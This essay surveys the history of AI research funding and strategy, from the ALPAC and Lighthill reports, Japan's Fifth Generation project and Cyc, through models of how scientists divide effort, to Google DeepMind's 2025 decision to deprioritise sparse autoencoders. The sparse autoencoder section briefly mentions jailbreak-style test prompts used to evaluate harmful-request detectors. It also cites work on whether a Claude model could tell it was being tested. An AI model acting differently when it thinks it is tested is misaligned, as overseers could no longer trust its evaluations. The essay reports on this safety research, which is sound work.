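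The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful machine translation system, though it did not call machine translation impossible. It recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, for its scientific value. For practical purposes it preferred aids for human translators. In a German experiment, translators who had a computer-made glossary of a text's technical terms made a third fewer errors, and those without one needed 66% more time on average. Pierce later proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics at four or five centres. He wanted large projects because small experiments with "miniature models of language" had misled researchers.

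Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless. According to *Machine Translation Resurrected* in The Scientist, the NSF paid no further attention to the field until 1985. But the decline had started before the report. The projects at Harvard, Michigan and the University of Washington had ended by 1964. Those at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s.

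Machine translation recovered after researchers changed their basic approach. The systems ALPAC examined relied on hand-written dictionaries and rules. The US Air Force and the European Commission both adopted one such system, Systran, in the 1970s. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM built a statistical program that learned to translate from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. Neural networks overtook statistical methods in the mid-2010s. Machine translation was therefore a workable goal, even though hand-written rules were probably a dead end for translating ordinary text well.

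ALPAC was right about the translation methods of its time, and its forecast held for about two decades. More funding might have produced the statistical methods sooner, but probably not by much, since they needed large collections of electronic text. Hutchins's best criticism is that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies. Businesses elsewhere had to translate between many languages, and research continued in Europe and Japan.

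### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council (SRC), the main public funder of university science, was receiving more and more requests for AI grants. Edinburgh, where Donald Michie had founded the country's oldest AI group, also wanted an expensive American computer. The SRC's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for a personal view of the field. Lighthill had no background in AI and spent about two months on the task. Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that he charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

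The review was less independent than it looked. Agar found that the SRC had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes as quite strong. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, goes further and says the review was meant to justify withdrawing funds from Michie's laboratory. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), Michie adds that the SRC's own computing committee had already recommended more support for machine intelligence. He had an obvious grievance, but he was right that the SRC had a second opinion and mostly ignored it.

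The SRC published the report with four replies as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

- Category A, advanced automation, aimed at practical tasks such as reading print, translating or assembling products.
- Category C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system, used programs as models in psychology and brain science.
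- Category B was meant to be a bridge between the other two. Lighthill also called it "building robots", and included programs that played chess or moved blocks around an imaginary table.

He thought that automation and brain research had clear aims and had achieved something, though less than people had hoped. In his view, the work meant to connect them had failed, so there was no unified field of AI to support. A general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

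### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical explanation for these disappointments was the combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Suppose a robot can choose between 10 actions at each step, and its computer can check a million sequences of actions per second:

| Steps in the plan | Sequences with 10 choices per step | Time to check them all | Sequences with 2 choices per step |
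|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds | 32 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours | 1,024 |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | 3.2 million years | About 1 million |

A computer a thousand times faster could plan only three steps further in the same time. Adding facts causes a similar problem. A program that looks for useful combinations of three facts has 161,700 to check if it stores 100 facts, and about 167 billion if it stores 10,000.

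The last column of the table shows the effect of the usual remedy, a heuristic, which is a rule of thumb for ignoring options that look unpromising. If the heuristic leaves only two choices at each step, the computer can check every 20-step plan in about a second. Lighthill knew this, but he pointed out that people supplied the heuristics from their own experience of each kind of problem. Programs worked when programmers had put in a lot of knowledge about a narrow subject, but general problem solvers were disappointing.

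John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, reviewed Lighthill's report in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He pointed out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed heuristics to reduce it. He thought Lighthill had missed the real difficulty, which was how to represent knowledge of the world in a program. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied in the Science Research Council's volume that nobody could yet know how far good heuristics would go with a large body of knowledge.

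Lighthill had shown that blind search could not produce general AI, and McCarthy agreed with him on this. But to rule out the whole field, Lighthill also needed to show that programs could never acquire good heuristics for themselves. He had no argument for this, and the only evidence was 25 years of experience with small computers. Hubert Dreyfus had made the same unsupported inference in 1965.

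### Lighthill's verdict on methods and his verdict on the field

The report holds up well as criticism of the methods of its time. McCarthy listed some of the same faults himself. He complained that researchers wrote papers to announce that a computer had done something new, often without explaining how the program worked. He also admitted that the inventors of some general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that turned out wrong. In the following decade, many AI researchers did what Lighthill's evidence suggested and built programs with detailed knowledge of narrow subjects.

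Lighthill's verdict on the field has weaker support and depends largely on how he drew his categories. He defined category "B", the bridge, as work that was neither useful in itself nor a study of the brain, so a success could easily end up in another category. In 1971 Terry Winograd had written a program that discussed an imaginary world of blocks in English. Lighthill admired it but counted its main contribution as psychology. Sutherland objected that Lighthill might be crediting the bridge's achievements to brain research, and that "B" should stand for basic research into how intelligence works. Michie compared robots to the wind tunnels that engineers use to test theories of flight, and argued that calling wind tunnels the bridge between aircraft and birds would overlook aerodynamics.

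Unlike some other contributors to the volume, the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham broadly accepted Lighthill's conclusions. He denied that AI deserved credit for programming techniques that others had often invented first, and thought the label too vague to base a funding policy on. The vagueness of the label was a reasonable argument for judging projects separately, but it counts as much against cutting AI as a whole as against giving it special support.

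Lighthill also forecast that over the next 25 years, roughly to 1997, automation and brain research would make substantial progress and grow apart, while work bridging the two would lose prestige and then money. He reported a general view that nobody would build a highly general system with a large body of knowledge in the 20th century. This was correct, although some of his correspondents had predicted human-scale intelligence in the 1980s. AI did split into specialities such as vision and speech. In 1986 Lighthill told an interviewer that the field had developed "very much as I forecast".

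He was wrong about learning, however. He wrote that recognising handwriting appeared completely out of reach, and that programs could learn to recognise spoken words only from very small vocabularies, such as the ten digits. By 1997 banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and shops sold dictation software with vocabularies of many thousands of words. He had also thought it unpromising to try to link studies of the brain with practical technology, but researchers had developed neural networks from an idea in those studies.

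The forecast that funding would fall helped cause the fall. Michie's robot project at Edinburgh lost its funding in February 1973, and many trained researchers went abroad. According to Williams (2024), Edinburgh's department of AI had only four academic staff by 1979. Official support returned in the 1980s with the Alvey programme for computing research, whose organisers used the term "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". Michie recalls that machine learning was hard to fit under this label. If so, the influence of Lighthill's report delayed a kind of work that he had underestimated.

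The effect outside Britain was probably small. Membership of SIGART, the AI group of an American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, according to the Communications of the ACM column. Some leading American laboratories faced tighter conditions, but mainly because Congress had told the defence research agency ARPA, renamed DARPA, to fund only work with a direct military purpose. Researchers abroad could therefore continue work that British laboratories had to drop. This limited the damage to AI but did little to help the researchers in Edinburgh.

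### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry planned its reviews in advance. In 1982 it opened a laboratory in Tokyo, called ICOT, under Kazuhiro Fuchi to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The core idea was that a computer could reason by drawing logical conclusions from stored facts and rules, with many processors working in parallel for speed. The early plans were for machines that could make at least 100 million logical inferences per second and translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

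The plan was for ICOT to develop the basic techniques in the first three years, larger components in the next four and a complete prototype in the last three. The ministry's advisers assessed the work between these stages, and ICOT presented its results at international conferences in 1984, 1988 and 1992.

These reviews adjusted details but kept the core idea, most likely because each stage mostly required ICOT to build something the next stage needed, such as a programming language or a machine with more processors. Competent engineers could build these things whether or not fast logical inference would lead to intelligent behaviour. Suppose a direction has a 10% chance of being sound, and that sound directions pass each review 90% of the time and dead ends 85% of the time. If the results are independent, three passes in a row raise the chance that the direction is sound only to just under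 12%.

Translation and conversation would have tested the core idea much better, but the planners left them until late and gradually reduced their ambitions. ICOT built parallel machines with hundreds of processors. By then, ordinary workstations were so fast that special hardware for logic had lost most of its advantage, and people still had to write the programs' rules. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

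The project did train many young researchers and advance parallel programming, as its defenders say, but the ministry could have gained these benefits without committing itself to logic programming for ten years. ALPAC's reviewers had asked people to read machine translations, and the ministry would have learned more from a similar test of a small translation system in 1984 than from another measurement of inference speed.

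### Expert systems and Cyc

Expert systems were also based on logic and hand-written rules. They attracted a great deal of money in the early 1980s. According to the Communications of the ACM column, the collapse of this boom was the real "AI winter", a period when faith in AI and funding for it both fell sharply.

One reason for the disappointment, according to Michie, was that developers usually got their rules by interviewing specialists. People lose the ability to explain a skill as it becomes automatic, so specialists often cannot say how they reached the right answer. The largest expert system Michie knew of in 1990, which a German company had built for Siemens, had more than 30,000 rules. Its developers had used a program to derive them from examples of decisions instead of interviewing specialists. Michie was promoting this rival method, so he was not neutral, but later progress in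 machine learning supports his view.

Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to do without such learning. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at MCC, a consortium that American companies had formed partly in answer to the Japanese project. His staff wrote down common-sense facts in logical form, for example that nobody can be in two places at once. Michie's objection applies less directly to facts like this, which people can state easily once they think of them. But there are a great many of them, and most have exceptions.

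In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By the time he died in 2023, it held roughly 30 million assertions, and people had spent an estimated 2,000 person-years and $200 million on it. Assertions are not quite the same as rules, so the sizes are hard to compare, but the labour was nearly six times the estimate. Lenat had expected that Cyc would eventually hold enough knowledge to learn mainly by reading, with people helping only when it had difficulty, but it never reached that point.

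Lenat's company, Cycorp, took over the Cyc project in the mid-1990s and was funded by government contracts and commercial work, such as a system that helped medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic find suitable patients for studies. Outsiders could not easily judge the rest of the project because most of the knowledge base was private.

Lenat argued that common sense is useful only in large quantities, so critics who tested Cyc early were bound to find it lacking. In 2023 he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also argued that Cyc could show each step of its reasoning, which language models could not do reliably, and that the two approaches should be combined. This was a fair criticism of language models at the time. But Lenat had originally claimed that Cyc was a route to general AI, and being a useful complement to language models would not make it one.

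Cyc's sponsors could have tested its progress fairly from the beginning. If Cyc was getting closer to learning by reading, each new fact should have needed less human work as its store of facts grew. Every two years, the sponsors could have picked a subject and asked how many hours people spent per thousand usable facts. If that figure had stopped falling, growth in the store would no longer have counted as progress. Instead, the sponsors changed over the decades, and none of them had to decide about the project as a whole.

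### Warning signs and sunk costs

Several warning signs were visible before funding ended. Machine translation did worse on ordinary text than in its first demonstration. The programs in Lighthill's survey improved mainly when people added more knowledge of the particular subject. ICOT could report more inferences per second and Cycorp more assertions, but both had much less to report about the abilities these were supposed to produce. The last sign is probably the most useful to a reviewer, who can check for it without a theory of intelligence by comparing what researchers measure with what they promised.

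Each of these signs justifies closer examination, but none is enough on its own to justify stopping. Neural networks also did badly on ordinary tasks for years before they succeeded.

Decisions about a large project can be distorted by sunk costs, which are money or work that no later decision can recover. Suppose a project has already cost $150 million and needs another $50 million, with a 10% chance of a result worth $300 million. The further work is worth $30 million on average, so the funder should stop, even if writing off the first $150 million is painful. If the remaining work cost only $20 million, the funder should continue, even though the project as a whole would lose money on average.

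People often use past spending as an excuse to continue, because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. The officials and researchers who know a project best are usually also the ones whose reputations depend on it. Critics can make the opposite error and treat a large bill as a reason to stop, but past spending matters only as evidence of what more money would achieve. When $20 million had not produced a translation system that people wanted to use, ALPAC had good reason to expect less from the next million.

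Cyc is a harder case because its past work was partly an asset. Lenat could reasonably point to the assertions already in the store as a reason to continue, since each one reduced the work that remained. But this argument assumed that Cyc's core idea was right, which was the point in dispute. If the idea was wrong, the store had little value for general AI.

### Stopping rules fixed in advance

Funders can set the conditions for stopping a project before it starts, when nobody yet has much to lose. Many DARPA programmes have "go/no-go" milestones, which are tests a team must pass to receive the next stage of funding. In GALE, which began in 2005, DARPA set accuracy targets for translating Arabic and Chinese and made continued funding depend on meeting them. Such a rule also weakens Feyerabend's objection that a project's defenders can always ask for a little more time, because they have already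 agreed to a deadline.

An earlier DARPA programme shows the limits of setting a test in advance. In 1971 the agency set out to produce systems that could understand connected speech within five years, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and less than 10% error. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the target in 1976, with 1,011 words and about 5% error. It did so partly by accepting only sentences that fitted a very restricted grammar, and DARPA decided against a follow-on programme. The agency had not settled beforehand what it would do if a system passed. Harpy's method of keeping only the most promising interpretations at each step later became standard in speech recognition, so the direction was better than DARPA's decision suggested.

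Funders will stop some sound directions even if they choose their milestones well. Suppose a ten-year programme costs 10 a year and has a 20% chance of being sound. After three years, funders apply a test that sound directions pass 80% of the time and dead ends pass 30% of the time. Of 100 such programmes, 4 sound ones and 56 dead ends fail, so a programme that fails still has a 6.7% chance (4 in 60) of being sound. Continuing it costs another 70. Stopping is right unless success is worth more than 1,050, which is 15 times the remaining cost.

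Continuing after a missed milestone would rarely be worthwhile for a project to build a better parts catalogue or translation service. Many funders would value general AI far more highly, so by the same reasoning they should continue after a failure. Failures still matter, because after two or three more the chance of success would be tiny. A better response to a missed milestone is to reduce the budget to what a few people need to work on the specific obstacle. Several of ARPA's early successes, including the beginnings of the internet, came from groups that it funded without formal review or promised results. This is a reason to leave some money outside any system of milestones, though these successes do not show how much similar funding achieved nothing.

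A funder that stops supporting a line of research can also state in advance what would make it reconsider. ALPAC's formula could have provided such a condition for machine translation. If readers had needed only 50% longer to read the machine's version, instead of twice as long, the break-even point would have risen from 17 readers to about 35. The sponsors could have repeated Carroll's experiment and the reading test every five years on the systems then available, including those from Europe and Japan, for a tiny fraction of the $20 million they had already spent.

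## Spreading effort and publishing failures

When a funder wrongly drops a research direction, the mistake does much less harm if somebody else keeps working on it. After ALPAC's report ended most American funding for machine translation, groups in Europe and Japan carried on. Even without improving its judgement, a community can therefore limit the harm of its mistakes by spreading its researchers over several directions and making sure they hear about each other's failures.

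### Why some people should work on the less likely option

Suppose 100 researchers can attack a problem by method A or method B. If they all use A, they have a 65% chance of solving it. If 50 of them use each method, A has a 60% chance of working and B has a 20% chance. If the methods succeed or fail independently, both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so splitting the researchers raises the chance of solving the problem to 68%. The second 50 researchers therefore add 5 percentage points if they work on A and 8 if they work on B, even though B will probably fail.

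Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, pointed out that sensible individuals may never divide themselves among different approaches. In his example, chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance. They all rationally choose X-rays and never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

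Kitcher also gave the real example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory. Kitcher thought science was better off for this, even if du Toit's own choice was irrational.

Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, which would let all the chemists believe in the X-ray approach while some of them built models. Kitcher replied that someone who only wants to hold true beliefs has no reason to spend years on the theory that is more likely to be false. That choice makes sense for someone who cares about what the whole community finds out, or who wants something else, such as a prize.

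How many people should work on B depends on how quickly extra effort stops helping. One of Kitcher's formulas for a method's chance of success is

P(n) = p·(1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of researchers, p is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and k sets how quickly the method responds to effort. The figures above fit this formula with a p of 65.5% for A and 21.8% for B, and a k of about 0.05 for both.

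| Researchers on A and B | A works | B works | At least one works, if independent | At least one works, if they cannot both work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 65.0% | 0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 85 and 15 | 64.5% | 11.5% | 68.6% | 76.0% |
| 70 and 30 | 63.4% | 16.9% | 69.6% | 80.3% |
| 50 and 50 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |

Kitcher assumed, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods could not both work. This makes dividing effort look better than it usually is. In AI, it is probably more common for B to rely on the same unproven assumption as A and to succeed only when A does. An equal division then lowers the community's chance of success from 65% to 60%. Two laboratories that train slightly different language models therefore give the community little protection against a flaw that all language models share.

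### Credit for being first

Kitcher suggested that selfish researchers might divide themselves better than high-minded ones. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 100 researchers use method A, each has a 0.65% chance of the prize. The first to switch to method B would have a 1.06% chance, so somebody switches, and others follow until about 15 people are using B. If the methods cannot both work, this raises the community's chance of solving the problem from 65% to 76%. The best division, with 39 people on B, would raise it to 81%.

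Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. As Weisberg (2010) describes it in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, researchers who want this credit have to consider both how likely a project is to succeed and how likely they are to finish first. The chance of success attracts them to the most promising project, and the risk that someone else will finish first keeps them away from crowded ones. Strevens argued that this divides researchers among projects in a way that is close to the best for society.

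This works only if researchers know what the others are doing. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 researchers choosing between an easy project and a hard one, rewarding each for how much they added to their project's chance of success. When everyone could see everyone else's choice, most worked on the hard project, which was right for a community of that size. Muldoon and Weisberg then placed the researchers on a 35 by 35 grid and let them see only the choices of those within a certain distance. When that distance was 12 units or less, most chose the easy project, and below 7 units nobody worked on the hard one. AI companies keep much of their research secret, so their researchers probably see less of the field than most scientists do.

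Some projects also need a minimum number of people before they have much chance. Suppose B needs 20 researchers to reach its full 20% chance. By the formula Kitcher used for such cases, one researcher alone on B would have a chance of only about 0.15%, which is worse than the 0.65% available on A, so nobody switches. But a laboratory of ten that moved together would have a 10% chance, or 1% for each member. Kitcher concluded that some "local autocracy", with laboratory directors who can move several people at once, may make a community more flexible.

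In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens later examined how one programme can attract far too many researchers even when scientists compete for priority. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that his defence of the priority rule assumes that published findings can be replicated. If researchers hurry to be first and get the answer wrong, their competitors may crowd into a direction that never worked.

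### When everyone hears the same bad news

A community can start out with its members well spread across different approaches and still abandon a good one if they all react to the same early results. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives the example of four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with a well-understood old one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but both researchers get mildly discouraging results, each 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better.

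When the four share their results, the highest estimate falls from 66% to 46%, so nobody tries the new treatment again, and further work on the old one cannot reveal the mistake. The chance of two such misleading results is 16% in this example. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 56% and she would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated small groups of researchers. Groups in which each person heard only from two neighbours found the better option more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone else, but they took much longer. A run of unlucky results could mislead everyone in a fully connected group at once, while in the other groups it affected only a few people.

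Medical researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers and had to return to it decades later. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) found that they had abandoned the idea before the large study that is usually blamed, which found no bacteria in the stomach. The paper examined the medical literature of the decade before that study. People have made much the same mistake about *Perceptrons*, blaming it for turning researchers away from neural networks when they had already turned away.

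The simulation results are also less general than they first appeared. Zollman claimed that less connected groups would do better at any setting of the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tried many more settings and found the advantage only where learning was very hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old option worked 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better option's success rate to 51%, in groups of ten with 1,000 trials per person in each round, the advantage was less than 2 percentage points. At 52.5% it had disappeared.

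The advantage of sparse connections also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups were right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while sparsely connected groups were right 100% of the time but took 1,977 rounds. Few funders would wait about a hundred times longer for a gain of less than one percentage point.

Rosenstock and colleagues still agree with Zollman that a community needs a variety of approaches for a while. They think there are better ways to get it than keeping researchers ignorant of each other's results. Some researchers can keep testing an option that looks worse, and everyone can demand more data before dropping it. But Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a community diverse can also delay its agreement on a theory that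 works.

Occasional sharing may be a reasonable compromise. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which groups searched for good solutions to a problem. People who saw one another's answers every round explored too little, while those who saw them every third round explored enough on their own and could still copy a good solution once somebody found it.

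### Has AI research become too uniform?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has complained that AI companies are herding towards language models. The top scores on ARC-AGI-3 fit his complaint, since the best four models are all LLMs from just three companies. But a leaderboard shows which directions have produced the best systems so far, and hundreds of people could be working on other ideas that don't appear on it.

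One way to measure uniformity is to square each direction's share of the field's resources, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total. Ten directions with equal shares give 10. If one direction has 91% and nine others have 1% each, the result is about 1.2, almost the same as for a field with a single direction. The result also depends on which resource is counted. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing and relatively few people, so a field whose papers cover many directions can still use most of its computing on one. Outsiders often can't check how computing is divided, because companies such as OpenAI don't publish the figures.

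The result also depends on how broadly one defines a research direction. The leading laboratories look nearly identical if "language models" is one direction, but more varied if next-token prediction, reinforcement learning and external memory count separately. The broad definition is the right one for someone who worries that all of these systems share a fatal flaw.

AI research may well become too uniform. Grant reviewers and language models have both tended to favour familiar ideas over unusual ones, and laboratories that use the same few models to choose their research could end up pursuing more similar ideas.

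There are also strong reasons to concentrate effort. Many ideas in AI show their value only at large scale, and a laboratory that divides its processors between two designs may be unable to train either at that scale. Under Kitcher's second formula, if a method needs the whole community to reach its full potential, everyone should work on the more promising method. Researchers who use the same successful method can also share tools, data and tests.

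However, this is mainly an argument for concentrating computing, and rival ideas at an early stage need people more than a giant training run. In the table above, moving the first 15 researchers from A to B lowers A's chance by half a percentage point and gives B an 11.5% chance. A community that values general AI highly should therefore fund a few serious attempts at something different, even if it gives language models nearly all its processors.

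### Why failures go unpublished

Researchers working in different directions can avoid repeating each other's mistakes only if they publish their failures. Suppose 20 groups separately test a useless idea, and each has a 5% chance of getting a good result by luck. The chance that at least one group gets such a result is about 64%. If only the lucky group publishes, readers see one success and no failures, and more groups try the idea.

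Groups that don't publish their failures usually have understandable reasons. Under the priority rule, researchers get credit for being first to discover something, but little for being first to show that a method does not work. A failure is also harder to interpret than a success, because the cause may be a bug or badly chosen settings, and ruling these out takes more work on an idea the researchers have already abandoned. A company may also gain if its competitors waste time on the same mistake.

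The workshop series "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which began at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, invites papers on ideas that should have worked but did not, and asks for an explanation of why. The workshops have made failures easier to publish but not much more rewarding, because a workshop paper usually helps a career less than a paper at the main conference.

Publishing failures quickly could also cause the problem in Zollman's example, where two unlucky trials discourage everyone. Researchers can reduce this danger by stating exactly what they tested and what they left open. A Google DeepMind team did this unusually well in 2025, when it explained why it was giving lower priority to a method it had spent much of its time on.

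### The tests of sparse autoencoders

A language model internally represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number often contributes to many unrelated concepts, so people cannot interpret the list directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of components, called latents, using only a few at a time. Researchers hoped that each latent would correspond to one concept that people could understand.

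Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a way of understanding neural networks rather than a route to general AI, but the decision about them was of the same kind. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had said its two main goals were to make SAEs work on larger models and to study their basic science. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Neel Nanda, who runs the team, described SAEs as the field's biggest bet.

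In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, members of that team, reported a test of whether the bet was working. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already be able to do something that simpler methods could not. They chose to test them on detecting when a user asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, much as an output unit did in Rosenblatt's perceptron.

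The team expected the linear probe to do well on familiar kinds of prompt. It thought SAEs might beat the probe on unfamiliar ones, because a detector that used only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test prompts used new tricks to get round a chatbot's safety training. The researchers also included requests that only looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

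The team scored each detector by how often it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one latent could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

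The SAEs also lost relevant information. A linear probe's score on the unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048 when the researchers gave it activations reconstructed by the original SAEs, and by 0.039 when they used the further-trained SAEs.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its training data. One of the latents that best separated the two kinds of training prompt responded to question marks, which showed the researchers that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before the main comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also detect such accidental patterns.

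Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result alone would not have made them change course. They also considered work by Kantamneni and colleagues, who had tested SAEs under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a strong simple method to compare them with. The team found this discouraging because they had wanted SAEs to perform better. Other groups had reported poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour.

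The DeepMind team therefore gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority and kept them as one tool among others. It speculated that the field had invested too much in them. But the team did not call SAEs a dead end, and it admitted that fundamental flaws were extremely hard to tell from fixable ones. It said it might return to them if it found an important and tractable question, or if there was significant progress on the main flaws, whereas *Perceptrons* gave no such conditions.

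### The replies and what happened next

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the main test provided little evidence about SAEs. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept in the model, might not beat a linear probe at this task. The team had in effect tested whether detectors work better on new data when they use only a few concepts, which Marks saw no strong reason to expect. If a simple method does a job well, interpretability may be unnecessary for that job.

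A member of the team answered that detecting harmful intent was the kind of task SAEs had to be useful for, and that a small gap would have been acceptable. The large gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, or that "harmful intent" was not a concept the model used. The test could not distinguish between these explanations, as Smith and colleagues had already acknowledged. So Marks was right about this one experiment, but his objection does less to explain why it had been so hard to find any important task on which SAEs clearly did better than other methods.

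In the same discussion, another researcher recalled that in 2023 his group had found simple methods that worked very well, such as subtracting the average activations of one class of examples from those of the other. The group published these results only as one figure in a longer paper and never compared its methods with SAEs, which were just coming into use. If it had given these results more prominence, the field might have had the strong comparison for SAEs two years earlier.

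*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends SAEs more broadly, arguing that the bad results all come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want, while SAEs are useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. This is plausible, and Smith and colleagues had also called exploration the most promising use. But this defence narrows the original claim after the failures, which Lakatos would have counted against the programme unless the narrower claim led to successful predictions. Supporters could meet that standard by using SAEs to find something important in a model that simpler searches had missed.

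By the end of 2025, the DeepMind team had moved further away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a measurable task connected to safety, trying the simplest methods first, and inventing new ones only when those fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports this approach with Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, in which a simple method of adjusting activations worked better than complex ones.

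One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that people can almost never explain in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. This is a reason for some researchers to ignore the DeepMind team's advice, but researchers could use the same argument to defend any other unproven idea equally well.

Some researchers continued to work on SAEs. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text, so that the latents could represent specialised concepts instead of mostly common, general ones. They reported that these SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately. But Kantamneni and colleagues had already warned that better reconstruction may not make SAEs more useful in practice.

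In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network kept its random starting values. In detectors that used five latents, the fully trained SAEs did only 3–8% better. This is a more serious problem for SAEs than losing to a linear probe, because it suggests that much of their apparent success did not depend on what they had learned.

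*Beyond SAEs* (October 2026) proposes finding concepts by sparse coding, an older technique that, like SAEs, describes data with a few components at a time. This replaces the core idea of SAEs if that idea was the autoencoder, but researchers are still pursuing the same direction if it was the sparse description.

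## Are large language models a dead end?

Like the dispute over sparse autoencoders, the one over large language models depends on what people take their core idea to be, but far more money is at stake. In July 2026, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that making these models larger would soon stop improving them. But several of the people who built modern AI expect the approach to fall short of general AI.

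The best-known sceptics are Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Gary Marcus. Each thinks language models lack something different, though people often quote them as if they agreed. A result that answers one sceptic's argument may not affect the others'.

### LeCun's argument from the physical world

LeCun designed the convolutional neural network, an early success in image recognition, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. His argument has three premises:

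1. Human-level intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world, including the effects of one's own actions.
2. Text contains only a small part of what a child learns about the world by watching it and acting in it.
3. A system that learns to predict text learns only what the text contains.

If all three are true, a larger model trained on more text will still fall short. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun told a Paris conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than even the largest chatbot learns from everything written on the internet.

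A rough calculation makes the comparison plausible. If a child is awake for 12 hours a day and its eyes take in 2 megabytes a second, it receives about 126 trillion bytes by the age of four, roughly as much as 30 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each. But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, since most of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next. Developers also train many current models on images and video.

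A better argument for the second premise appears in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by a panel of the scientific society AAAI. According to its chapter on robots, writers leave out the everyday knowledge they assume readers share, and passively watching video does not teach a system how to act either. LeCun's own plan therefore needs more than video, and he intends to combine video with systems that act and learn from the consequences.

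Defenders of language models mostly dispute the third premise. A model may have to work out what is going on in a detective story or a physics solution to predict its ending well. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a system with the abilities the term "world model" implies should be called one, however it was built. He is right about the term, but a system can show some of these abilities in writing and still be unable to pick up a cup.

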